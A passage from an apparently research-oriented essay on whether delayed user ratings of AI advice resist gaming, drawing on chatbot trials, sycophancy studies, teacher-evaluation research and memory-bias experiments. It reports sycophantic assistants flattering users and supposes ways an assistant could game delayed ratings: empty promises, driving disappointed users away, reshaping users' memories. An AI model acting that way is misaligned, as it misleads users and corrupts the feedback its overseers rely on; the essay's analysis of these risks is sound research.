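After these corrections, the ratings alone are weak evidence that consequences correct one kind of mistake and not the other. The December conversations are better evidence that some users suffer serious consequences and go on believing, although an AI wrote the summaries. They come from a different sample than the ratings, so they can't show that the users who lost money also pressed thumbs-up.

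### Users who regret it and say nothing

Nobody in the study rated the same advice before and after its consequences. The researchers compared different conversations and could not follow a user from one to the next. Someone might give Claude's draft message a thumbs-up, send it, get blocked by the recipient and never mention it. The study would still record a positive rating for a conversation with distortion potential. The high ratings in that category may therefore include many that users would now take back.

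Sharma and colleagues recognise that this makes their counts of actualised distortion too low. Many more people could regret advice without rating it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a 2025 study of a chat tool for programmers, users rated only about 0.6% of turns over nine weeks.

A company could reach some of these people by asking them for a delayed rating. The user whose ex blocked her has no reason to reopen the chat and look for the thumbs-down button, but she might answer a question about the chat a week later. The thumbs data can't measure this advantage of delayed ratings, and trials that follow the same users for weeks are better suited to it. The man who thinks his colleague is a spy would answer too, but his rating would probably still be favourable.

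A thumbs-down after a regretted action is also ambiguous. Users press the button under a particular reply, but the study treats the rating as a judgement of the whole conversation. The classifiers read only what came before the rated reply, so any regret they found was expressed before that reply. The user might be rating the advice that went wrong, or Claude's response to hearing about it.

Either way, Claude usually had a chance to respond to the user's regret before being rated, and the ratings were still low. This is modest evidence that talking to the assistant again doesn't easily prevent a low rating when the user already knows the advice went badly. But there is no sign in the study that anyone had trained Claude to prevent such ratings, for example by blaming the user's ex.

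## Users of AI advice followed for weeks, with and without further conversations

A researcher could test whether waiting makes ratings easier to game by having people rate some advice immediately, letting half of them keep talking to the assistant, and having everyone rate the same advice again a month later. Another group could use an assistant trained to raise the second rating. Nobody seems to have run this trial, but several recent ones include parts of it. They followed people for days or weeks after an AI advised them, with different amounts of later contact. None of them trained an assistant on delayed ratings or had one try to change what users remembered, so at best they show how opinions develop when nobody is trying to game the ratings.

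### One conversation, then nothing for two weeks

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers questioned the participants again two to three weeks later and arranged no conversations in between, although participants were presumably free to use other chatbots.

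Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the hobby group, whose assistant had also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same.

Straight after the conversation, participants judged things like how concrete, safe and valuable the advice was, and whether they intended to follow it. At the follow-up, they answered a different question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", on a five-point scale. Because the questions differed, the trial can't show whether anyone's opinion of the advice rose or fell.

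The late answers may still have been accurate. Both the answers and the change in well-being since before the conversation were about the same in the two groups, so discussing a problem brought no extra benefit and people reported none. In both groups, those who had followed the advice answered about one point higher than those who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more. But people answered the late question and rated their well-being on the same day, so a good mood could have raised both. The late question also referred to "the advice you followed", which must have puzzled people who hadn't followed any. And when the assistant had personal information about the user, well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher, but the average answer to the late question was not.

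Measuring mood later did remove one misleading difference. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer who rewarded an assistant for the user's mood at the end of a conversation would have taught it to steer users away from discussing their problems.

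The late question might have its own weakness if acting on advice makes people think better of it, because flattery could then raise late ratings by getting more people to act. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, although an overall sycophancy score showed no clear link. But the links between flattery and acting on advice, and between acting on advice and thinking better of it, are correlations, and something else may explain both. People keen to change their lives might attract more praise, follow more advice and feel better anyway.

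The trial's participants also had little bad advice to discover later, unlike the shopper with the wrong television. A second model screened every message and had GPT-4o replace any that looked harmful. Even without this filter, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message.

A smaller trial came closer to collecting the same judgement twice. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared people who had one session with a chatbot to people who took a survey without a chatbot. Straight afterwards, 61.7% of the chatbot users and 19.3% of the others said they had experienced a sudden insight. A week later, the figures among those who responded were 55.7% and 22.8%. The gap shrank from 42 points to 33, so most of it remained. These figures don't measure whether the insights were any good, and nothing that happened in that week was likely to show it.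 People who got nothing from the session may also have been less likely to answer again, in which case the real decline was steeper.

Other things can change a user's mind during the wait, even if the user doesn't talk to the assistant again. In the small field study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, some participants reconsidered old advice because a Slack message, a related conversation or something they read happened to remind them of it. A user who gets no such reminder may repeat their first opinion, or as much of it as they remember.

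### Twelve conversations in three weeks

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks. All three assistants used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions.

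The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm. In each, the user was considering or had already done something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After every conversation, users rated how helpful it had been and how well the assistant had understood them. The sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one on both ratings throughout the three weeks. Feeling understood was the only measure that rose over time, and it rose fastest with the sycophantic assistant.

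Users rated each of the twelve conversations immediately, and nobody went back in week three to rate the advice from week one. But by then users had had some time to see what the early advice led to. If it had harmed many of them and they had blamed the assistant, its lead should have shrunk. It didn't, which is weak evidence against the idea that experience quickly corrects a flattered user. The evidence is weak because some users may never have acted on the advice, and someone who ends a friendship in January may not miss it until summer. A user could also regret last week's advice about a friend and still find today's advice about sleep helpful.

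Part of the sycophantic assistant's lead may reflect a real benefit, because people value being understood, but they don't seem to have thought its advice was better. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which 391 people each had a single conversation. The sycophantic assistant scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

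The trial did find one possible harm. Users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral assistant. Both groups used an AI, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it. The difference is also small, and the researchers listed this measure in advance as exploratory.

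If the effect is real, a delayed rating would almost certainly miss it. A user can't notice being a fifth of a point less satisfied than she would have been with a different assistant. The researchers could detect the effect only because they had a second group for comparison. A user who did notice that she was enjoying evenings with friends less would probably blame her friends rather than the assistant.

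She might even think better of the assistant as a result. Users of the neutral assistant felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for users of the sycophantic one. In a statistical analysis, this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The analysis relies on correlations among things measured after the experiment began, so it can't establish what caused what. But it suggests how a harm could leave a late rating unchanged or raise it. Like Alice, who became content with eating badly, the user would sincerely report her opinion, by a standard the assistant had helped to change.

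Repeated contact could also cut users off from people who might correct them. In the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, it was a colleague who told one participant that ChatGPT's workplace policy no longer existed. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with an assistant and then imagine taking it to a friend, partner or relative. After talking to the sycophantic assistant, people felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough. The effect was modest after one conversation. In the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic assistant spent no less time with other people, though they could have spent that time talking about something else.

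The three-week trial tested a weak form of later contact, because the researchers reset the chat history after each conversation. The assistant couldn't ask how last week's advice had gone or offer an excuse for it unless the user brought it up.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant with a memory. Participants talked to an assistant about relationships once a day for five days, and the researchers analysed the 992 who finished. For one group, the assistant received a summary of the earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a questionnaire about the user's life, and for a third, it started afresh each day.

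In all three groups, users came to see the assistant as more competent and useful, and they felt closer to it. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Usefulness rose by about half a within-person standard deviation over the same period. Neither kind of personalisation made any of these ratings rise significantly faster, so memory alone added little over five days in an assistant that wasn't trying to improve its ratings.

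The rise itself may matter more for delayed ratings. Suppose each further conversation makes a user like the assistant more, and that this improves the user's opinion of older advice. The same advice would then be rated higher after five more conversations than after none. If every version of an assistant gained equally, comparisons between versions would still be fair. But a version that got users to come back more often would gain more, so it could raise its delayed ratings without giving better advice. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o did bring more people back each day.

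The two trials with repeated contact only partly support this conjecture. Ratings rose when Akbulut and colleagues asked how useful the chatbot was, but they didn't rise over three weeks when Ibrahim and colleagues asked how helpful each conversation was. The sense of a relationship rose in both trials, as closeness in one and as feeling understood in the other. People may warm to an assistant without thinking more highly of any particular piece of advice. The daily topics also differ in ways that could affect usefulness. An assistant can offer more practical help with the last topic listed, planning a difficult conversation, than with the first, describing an ideal relationship.

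After the fifth conversation, Akbulut and colleagues also measured regret by asking users how far they agreed that sharing information about themselves with the AI had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. The answers didn't differ significantly between the assistants with personal information and the one without.

That result is weak evidence about regretted advice. Users answered questions about what they had told the assistant, not about whether they regretted following its suggestions. They answered only once, directly after the final conversation, when those who had just planned a difficult talk with a partner or parent had not yet had it. Every group had also talked to an assistant five times, so there was no comparison group without further conversations. Still, the questions would be easy to adapt. Asking people a month later whether they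 would follow the same advice again would give a usable delayed rating, which could be considered alongside the low thumbs ratings that Claude users gave after actions they regretted.

### Who is still there to answer

All of these designs depend on people answering the later questions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. When they repeated the survey about a year later, a much longer wait than in the other studies, only 439 took part.

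| Study | Time until the last answers | Share who gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | About 44 hours | 39% of conversations |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days | 90% of those who did the first session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 84% of those with an assistant |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | 95% |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | 37% |

The length of the wait explains only part of this. The study with the shortest wait lost more than half of its second ratings, perhaps partly because some of its email-triggered requests never appeared. The three studies with high follow-up rates paid people by the hour or gave a bonus for finishing. Luettgau and colleagues raised their rate from £12 to £18 an hour for the second session. Ordinary users who get a pop-up about last month's chat have no such incentive to reply.

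Most of the people missing from the year-long study could not be contacted, because the researchers had recruited participants through Prolific and about 60% of the original group had since stopped using it. Of the roughly 478 people who could still be reached, 439 (about 92%) replied.

The people who returned still differed from those who dropped out. The best predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific before the study. Heavy users of the chatbots and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average had 37% lower odds of returning, all else being equal. If Zhang and colleagues had asked for a delayed rating, light users, people with lower well-being and experienced survey-takers would have been overrepresented. Heavy users would have been underrepresented, although they had presumably had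 the most later contact and their ratings would have been the most useful for testing whether contact distorts opinions.

A company that asks for ratings inside its own app has nearly the opposite problem, because it misses people who have quit. Of the 439 people who returned for the Prolific survey, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, and a question inside Character.AI's app wouldn't have reached them. Heavy users were more likely to still be using the chatbots.

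Zhang and colleagues twice asked people to describe their relationship with chatbots in a few words. The number whose descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. But this comparison covers only the 331 people who were still using chatbots the second time, so it leaves out everyone who had grown tired of them and stopped.

A delayed rating can rise because unhappy users leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people take an assistant's advice. It turns out well for 60, who would rate it 5, and badly for 40, who would rate it 2. If all of them answered, the average would be 3.8. Now suppose the app asks only people who still use it, and 54 of the satisfied users and 16 of the disappointed ones remain. The average rises to 4.3. If only 4 of the disappointed users remain, it reaches 4.8.

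An assistant trained on that average would score higher if it drove disappointed users away, even without distorting their memories or talking to them again. Immediate ratings are less vulnerable to this because users are still in the conversation when they are asked, although most ignore the question then too.

Statistical corrections only partly solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return from factors such as earlier well-being, chatbot use and number of Prolific tasks, then adjusts the later results for possible links between returning and the outcome. The researchers caution that this can't remove all the bias from factors they didn't observe. For a delayed rating, the most important unobserved factor would be how the advice turned out, which nobody knows when the advice is given and which the missing users never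 report.

A developer can at least calculate how far the missing answers could shift the average. Suppose the users who answer give an average of 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. If 95% have answered, the average for all users must be between 3.85 and 4.05. If 37% have answered, it could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.6.

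## Students' ratings of teachers at the end of a course and after graduation

None of those trials both asked users for the same rating twice and separately measured whether the advice had helped them. Research on university teaching includes ratings at the end of a course, ratings by the same students years later, and exam results in later courses that build on the first, though no single study has all three. Teachers also have a reason to raise their ratings, because many universities consider these ratings when deciding whom to hire and promote.

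### Calculus at the US Air Force Academy

Students usually choose their teachers, so a teacher whose students do well may have attracted good students. The US Air Force Academy avoids this problem by assigning students to teachers at random in its compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the academy's records on 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

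All introductory calculus teachers followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. They divided the marking by question, with one teacher marking question 1 for all students and another marking question 2, for example, so that nobody could be generous to their own class. All students then had to take further courses that required calculus, such as physics and aeronautics, even if they planned to major in the humanities.

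For each calculus teacher, Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse the teacher's students did in calculus than expected from their school records and test scores. They made the same estimate for the later courses and compared both with the teacher's average ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the teachers in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. Ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with results in calculus and −0.31 with results in the later courses. The teacher whose students did worst in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

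Higher ratings went with worse later results even when students were asked about their learning instead of the teacher's manner. Teachers who scored a point higher on how much students said they had learned in the course had an effect on later results that was 0.47 standard deviations lower. All six questions that Carrell and West report showed the same pattern, although three of the links were significant only at the 10% level.

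Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. The teachers saw the exam in advance, so some may have spent their lessons preparing students for it while others taught the subject more broadly. Students of less experienced teachers did better in calculus and worse later, which fits this explanation. But students who got a disappointing calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards, in which case their calculus teachers would get credit for the students' extra effort.

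A correlation of −0.31 is also modest. In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Carrell and West made the milder claim that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement across all the subjects they examined. It is safer to conclude that good ratings did not indicate lasting benefit than that they indicated harm.

### Why students might mark down a good teacher

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, whose graduates take civilian jobs. For each compulsory course, Bocconi randomly assigned the students who entered in 1998 to a new class, and all classes in a degree programme took the same exam.

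In the July 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues calculated how well the students from each of 230 classes did in their other compulsory courses from that term onwards. They adjusted for differences between the students, then removed whatever they could explain by class size, the mix of students and the teacher's known characteristics, such as age and rank. They treated the remainder as the teacher's effectiveness.

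Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective received overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. By contrast, teachers whose students did better in the teacher's own exam received higher ratings. Students filled in the questionnaires before that exam, so they weren't rewarding a grade they had already received. Braga and colleagues also adjusted for students' earlier grades, to check whether students were catching up after a bad teacher, and the estimates of effectiveness changed little.

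Their explanation is that good teaching makes students work. In their model, a teacher divides the course between real teaching, which takes up a share μ, and coaching for the exam. Coaching gives everyone the same grade, c, without any effort. Real teaching gives a grade h(e) that rises with the student's effort e, so the overall grade is

grade = μ h(e) + (1 − μ) c

The student's satisfaction is the grade minus the burden of effort, e²/(2η), where η is the student's ability. Effort is less of a burden for more able students, so they work harder. If the student chooses the effort that maximizes satisfaction, a small increase in μ changes satisfaction by h(e) − c. More real teaching therefore pleases students only if they can earn a higher grade by working than they would get from coaching.

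In an invented example, coaching gets every student a grade of 7.5 out of 10. With real teaching, a weaker student gets 8, but subtracting 1 point for the effort leaves 7. A stronger student gets 10, and subtracting 1.5 points for effort leaves 8.5. The weaker student therefore prefers the coach, despite getting a better grade from the real teacher.

Two other findings fit the model. Ratings agreed better with the teacher's effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. Since the questionnaire asked about the whole course, this suggests that they were partly reporting how they felt that day.

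The radio station WUTC (2014) reported Pellizzari's view that ratings may measure the opposite of good teaching and so encourage bad teaching. The two studies don't show that ratings encourage bad teaching, because they compared teachers who already taught differently. Neither tested whether teachers change their methods to get better ratings.

### The same students after graduation

If students mark down demanding teachers because the work is unpleasant, they might rate them higher later, when the work is over and they can still use what they learned. Critics of student ratings have long expected this. According to Wachtel, they argue that graduates will see their teachers, particularly the demanding ones, differently after more years have passed.

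Overall and Marsh (1980), in *Students' evaluations of instruction*, asked the same students to rate the same courses twice, once at the end of the course and again several years later, at least a year after graduation. Marsh (1984), in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, reports that across 100 courses, the average ratings from the two occasions had a correlation of 0.83, and the median rating was nearly the same both times. Since even two groups of students from the same class wouldn't agree perfectly, 0.83 is close to the highest correlation one could expect.

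Marsh cites a study in which Firth also found good agreement between the ratings students gave at graduation and those they gave a year later. Aleamoni (1999) describes research from 1951 in which people five to ten years out of university rated teachers much as current students did, though it compared different people rather than following the same people over time.

Individual students' ratings changed in ways that the averages don't show. The correlation between a student's rating at the end of the course and the same student's rating after graduation was only 0.59. That is still far higher than the correlation between the ratings of two students in the same class, which was typically between 0.2 and 0.3.

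Some of what lasted must have been personal, such as how well the student and teacher suited each other. *How reliable are students' evaluations of teaching quality?* (2016) found that this match accounted for more of the variation in ratings than anything else it measured. A student who enjoyed a teacher's jokes may still remember them fondly five years later, whether or not the student remembers the calculus.

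### The teacher they didn't have

Marsh concludes that the perspective students gain over time doesn't change their ratings. Marsh and Hocevar (1991), in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness*, say the follow-up counters the claim that students would judge teachers differently once they had needed the material in later courses or after graduation. On this view, the early ratings were already sound.

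Reviews of the wider research give this view some support. Feldman (2007), in *Identifying Exemplary Teachers and Teaching*, quotes a 1987 overview in which Marsh calls ratings "reasonably valid" but admits that they agree only modestly with some other measures of good teaching. Marsh and Roche (1997) argue that no single measure of good teaching is enough, which would apply to results in later courses too. These reviews came out before the studies at the academy and Bocconi, which contradict them only in part. Both studies also found that ratings rose with results in the same course, so the disagreement is over whether ratings reflect learning that lasts.

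Exam results are also a flawed measure of teaching. *Student Ratings*, a review by Kulik, repeats the philosopher Michael Scriven's warning that a teacher can get good exam results by pressuring students so much that they abandon their other classes. This is a fair objection to judging teachers by their own exams, but a weaker one to the Bocconi measure, which includes other courses from the same term and would therefore penalise such a teacher.

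Another possible explanation for the close agreement between early and late ratings is that the graduates had learned almost nothing new about their teachers. A graduate who struggled with aeronautics cannot tell whether her calculus teacher was to blame, because she took only one calculus course and does not know how she would have done after a different one. She could as easily blame the subject, the aeronautics teacher or herself.

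Carrell and West could detect the teacher's effect only because similar students were assigned to different teachers by chance, and even then the effect was tiny. A calculus teacher who was one standard deviation better at preparing students for later courses raised their results in those courses by 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly half a mark out of 100. At Bocconi, the average difference between the best and worst teacher of a course was about 3% of a student's later grades, which Braga and colleagues estimate was worth 14 euros a month in starting pay. Students couldn't detect differences this small by comparing themselves with friends from other classes, because the friends differ from one another by much more.

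Waiting longer would not help either, because it would not supply the missing comparison. In another ten years, the graduate would know more about what happened to her, but she still would not know what would have happened with the other teacher.

The shopper who wanted an 8K television could judge his purchase without knowing how other customers had done. Much of what people ask an assistant for, such as help with a CV, is more like the calculus course, because someone who finds a job in four months can't tell whether they would have found one in three with a better CV.

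A university that assigns students to teachers at random could supply the missing comparison by telling graduates how each teacher's students did later, and the graduates' ratings might then change. But the university would already have those results, which measure the teaching better than the ratings do.

Graduates may also have repeated their original opinion because they remembered it better than the lessons, or misjudged how much they knew before the course. Either would produce stable ratings even if the first ones were unsound.

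### Three studies with different pieces missing

Nobody compared the graduates' ratings with how much their teachers had helped them, so the studies, even combined, don't show that graduates still prefer teachers who helped them less.

| | Rating at the end of the course | Rating by the same students after graduation | Teacher's effect on other courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | Yes | No | Yes |
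| Braga and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overall and Marsh | Yes | Yes | No |

The studies also took place decades apart and covered different kinds of course. The early ratings in Overall and Marsh's 100 courses may have been a better guide to lasting benefit than the ratings of calculus courses at a military academy, or they may have been just as poor. Their stability doesn't show which, because students could have kept either an accurate opinion or a mistaken one.

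The Bocconi students would have been hard to follow up because their questionnaires were anonymous. Aleamoni describes this as a general problem for such research, in which representative groups of former students are also hard to find. Overall and Marsh's second round covered only graduates, so it left out anyone who had left partly because of bad teaching. As with the companion chatbots, the people who left might have given the most informative answers.

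Even if all the results had come from one university, they would leave a wide range of possibilities. Let a be the correlation between early and late ratings, 0.83, and let b be the correlation between early ratings and lasting benefit. For b, take the academy's −0.31 and treat it as an ordinary correlation. The correlation between late ratings and lasting benefit must then lie between these limits:

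ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

That works out at −0.26 ± 0.53, or between −0.79 and 0.27. The graduates' ratings could have been much more misleading than the ones they gave as students, or they could have become slightly informative. They had changed too little to have become a good guide to which teachers had helped.

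## A study-skills course remembered as more useful than it was

A graduate who says calculus taught her a lot is comparing what she knew after the course with what she remembers knowing before it. If she remembers knowing less than she did, she credits the course with the difference. *Getting what you want by revising what you had* (Conway and Ross, 1984) reports an experiment on this kind of error.

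Schwarz (2007), in *Retrospective and Concurrent Self-Reports*, summarises a study in which students rated their study skills and then took a training course. As the researchers had expected, the course did not improve their skills on any objective measure. Afterwards, the students remembered their initial skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, even though the researchers had given them incentives to recall their earlier ratings accurately.

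Suppose a student rates her skills at 5 out of 10 before the course and 5 after it, but remembers having started at 4. She believes she improved by one point, although her ratings didn't change. She can sincerely report that the course helped without exaggerating her current skills.

### Working backwards from the present

Ross's explanation is that people reconstruct their past from a theory of how they should have changed. In Schwarz's account, people store little information about how skilled they were or how much something hurt. When asked, they start from the present and look for a reason to think the past was different. A course gives them one, because courses are supposed to improve people. The students therefore lowered their estimate of how skilled they had been, which made the course look effective.

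The same thing can happen with medical treatment. Schwarz cites a study by Linton and Melin in which people with back pain recorded their pain before a treatment programme and afterwards remembered it as worse than they had recorded. Schwarz remarks that asking patients whether they feel better than before is the most efficient way to "improve" a treatment's success rate.

These theories can also be about things other than improvement. In another study he cites, women kept daily diaries of their mood and physical symptoms and later recalled a particular day. Those who thought of menstruation as distressing remembered feeling worse during it than they had recorded at the time. They showed no such bias when recalling days when they were not menstruating.

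People may remember more improvement than occurred because they want to have improved, as well as because they expect the course to work. *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, cites Conway and Ross in suggesting that people look for signs of change to avoid admitting that they wasted time and money. *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self* (2003) proposes that people sometimes criticise their former selves to feel better about their present ones. A ten-minute chat with an AI assistant takes little time or money, so the user has little to justify, but can still believe that the advice was bound to work.

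### A promise made in the first conversation

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so applying them to one is an inference. Suppose an assistant gives a nervous speaker some exercises and tells him he will feel much more confident within a month. He does the exercises, which have no effect, and never opens the chat again. A month later, the company asks how much the advice helped. He feels about as confident as he did at the start, but he expects the exercises to have worked, so he concludes that he used to be more nervous. He gives the advice a 4 instead of a 2.

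The assistant would have raised this delayed rating just by making a prediction, because he revised his memory of the past himself. It would not have given him a false account of the past, whereas the experimenter does give one in studies of the misinformation effect. It also would have needed no later contact with him, so a company could not prevent this by blocking every further conversation before the rating.

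An experiment on self-help tapes gives the inference some support. Manufacturers claimed that these tapes improved memory or self-esteem through spoken messages too faint to hear consciously. *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991) tested them on 237 people who wanted one of these benefits. The experiment varied the labels and contents separately, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape. After a month, neither kind of tape had its claimed effect. Everyone improved somewhat on both measures, whichever tape they had, and more than a third had the illusion of improvement.

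So people can believe for a month in a benefit that a product didn't provide. But they chose to try the tapes because they wanted that benefit, and using them throughout the month must have reminded them of the promise. One remark from an assistant four weeks earlier would probably have less effect. Believing that one has improved is also not quite the same as giving the advice a higher rating, though it could easily lead to one.

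The way people reconstruct the past could also deprive an honest assistant of credit. Schwarz explains that people with no reason to expect change tend to assume too much stability, so their estimates of their past income, drinking and pain are too close to the present figures. Someone whose emails have slowly improved with an assistant's help, and who was never told to expect it, may think she always wrote that well. Delayed ratings would then still reward an assistant for empty promises but give less credit for real help. An honest assistant could recover some of that credit by telling users truthfully what to expect.

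Promises should raise ratings most when the user can't easily check them. If the assistant promises that a washing machine will fit through the kitchen doorway, the user will find out when it arrives. Confidence, study skills and mood have no such clear test, and few users write down how they felt before they asked for help. Even then, a large promise could backfire by making an ordinary result disappointing. The experiments suggest that delaying ratings won't reliably prevent this kind of gaming, but they don't show that a delay makes it easier, because a promise can also raise the immediate rating, perhaps by more.

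### When the later judgement is better

Howard, a psychologist at the University of Houston, saw similar gaps between first and later ratings and thought the later ones could be more accurate. People who haven't learned a skill often don't know what it involves, so they can't judge how good they are at it.

A man might rate himself 7 out of 10 as a listener before taking a course that teaches him to notice how often he interrupts. Afterward he interrupts much less, but he also holds himself to a higher standard, so he gives himself a 6. The drop makes it look as if the course made him a worse listener. If he rates his old self by his new standard, he gives a 3, and the rise from 3 to 6 shows the improvement.

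Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, argued that such a change of standard can make even a randomised experiment misleading. The course changes the standard of the people who take it, so a 6 from them no longer means the same as a 6 from people who didn't. As a remedy, he suggested the retrospective pretest, in which people rate their starting point after the course, either in place of a rating beforehand or in addition to it.

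Howard and colleagues argued for this method in 1979 with five studies of different treatments, including data on how accurately each method measured their effects. Nakonezny and Rodgers later found moderate evidence that people who received a treatment had changed their standards. Changes calculated from the retrospective ratings agreed better with an objective measure than those calculated from ordinary before-and-after ratings. This supports Howard's argument, though the result comes from one setting. The shift in standards was also smaller when the points on the rating scale had explicit descriptions and when people rated their knowledge.

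The evidence is less clear in *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, a 2017 study of people learning to help others in conversation. Objective measures of the trainees' skills improved, but their own ratings didn't. It looks as if the course raised the trainees' standards, which hid a real gain. However, the people they helped didn't report an improvement in skills either, and those people hadn't taken the course, so it couldn't have raised their standards. The ratings of session quality and of the relationship between the trainee and the person being helped are better evidence of raised standards. Both groups mostly agreed on these before training, but afterwards the trainees rated them lower than the people they helped did.

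The first rating can be wrong for other reasons. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) describe how Aiken and West used retrospective pretests to detect several of them, including inexperience, a wish to make a good impression and a wish to justify one's condition. A user who exaggerates a problem when first describing it to an assistant will seem to have made progress whatever the assistant does.

If Howard is right about a particular skill, delaying the rating could help an assistant that teaches it. A tenant who learns from an assistant how to read a lease may realise only later how little she understood when she signed her last one, and then value the lesson more. But a company that asked her to rate her own understanding before and after the conversation might conclude that the assistant had taught her nothing.

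### Tests of both views

The two explanations are hard to separate because they predict the same gap. Let B be the rating people give before a course, A the rating they give after it, and R their later rating of where they started. The ordinary measure of improvement is A − B and the retrospective one is A − R, so they differ by B − R. Ross and Howard both expect R to be lower than B, but Ross attributes the difference to error in R and Howard attributes it to error in B.

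*Assessment of two different types of bias*, a 2014 study of medical students, tried to measure the two effects separately. Students' retrospective ratings of their starting ability were slightly lower than their ratings at the time, which changed the estimated gain by an average of 3.3%. The researchers attributed this to changed standards. Some students could see their current and retrospective ratings side by side, which would make it easy to widen the gap if they believed they had learned a lot. This changed the estimated gain by a further 1.4%. Both effects are small, but the split between them is doubtful because students can believe a course must have improved them without seeing the two ratings together. Some of the 3.3% could therefore be Ross's effect.

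Other researchers asked patients how they arrived at their answers. A retrospective pretest assumes that people judge past and present by the same standard when they rate both together, and that they remember their earlier condition accurately. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (2015) supported neither assumption. Looking back, patients often described their original condition differently or had a different period in mind. Questions about overall health and trouble taking a short walk were among the worst affected. A 2010 study of older hospital patients, *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, also concluded that recall errors probably affect such ratings, and adjusted for them.

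Whether a programme appears to work can depend on the rating method. In *Evaluation of a Workplace Active Rest Program in Office Workers* (2023), most of the benefits appeared only when workers looked back, while their before-and-after ratings showed an improvement only in the neck muscles. This difference alone doesn't show which set of ratings was right.

Hill and Betz, in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest* (2005), could compare their results with earlier published trials of the same programme by other researchers. Ordinary before-and-after ratings gave effects about the same size as those trials. This favours the ordinary ratings, but less strongly if the trials also relied on self-ratings. Hill and Betz recommend ordinary pretests for measuring a programme's effects and retrospective ones for learning how people experience the change. *Back to the future* (2020) treats response shift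 as undisputed but says that it doesn't always occur.

Conway and Ross's result is hard to explain by a change in the standard students used to judge themselves. A stricter standard should lower a student's opinion of both her past and present skills, so if her skills haven't changed, she shouldn't think they have improved. Conway and Ross also rewarded students for recalling their original answers rather than reassessing their old skills, though a new standard might still distort those memories. But the experiment tested a course that didn't work, so it can't show that people misjudge their starting point after an effective course.

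This result makes delayed ratings hard to interpret. When users remember starting from a lower level than they reported at the time, they may be misremembering if the advice was useless, or seeing their earlier ability more accurately if it taught them something. A company can't tell which without already knowing whether the advice helped, which is what it wanted to learn from the rating.

An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the lesson and the promise independently, as the tape researchers did with contents and labels. Some people would get real lessons and others empty ones. Half of each group would be told to expect improvement, and the other half that the researchers were only checking whether the instructions were clear. Everyone would take an objective test before and after. If Ross is right, a promise should make people remember a lower starting point even when the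 lesson is empty. If Howard is right, a real lesson should do so even without a promise, and people's estimates of their improvement should match the test. A waiting-list group would show how much memories drift without any lesson.

A company could rely less on memory by saving what the user started with. Showing her an old rating of her own writing would guard against Ross's error but not Howard's, because the old rating might have been naive. Showing her the old letter beside a recent one she wrote alone would let her judge both by her current standard. The nervous speaker would have nothing similar to compare unless he happened to record himself.

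## Misleading accounts given soon after an event or long after it

The nervous speaker changed his own memory of the past, helped only by the assistant's first promise. An assistant that talks to him again could also give him a false account, such as by mentioning how badly he was shaking before his last speech when he had been fairly calm. Psychologists have studied the effect of such accounts for fifty years, mostly on people who have watched a film or slides of a crime or an accident.

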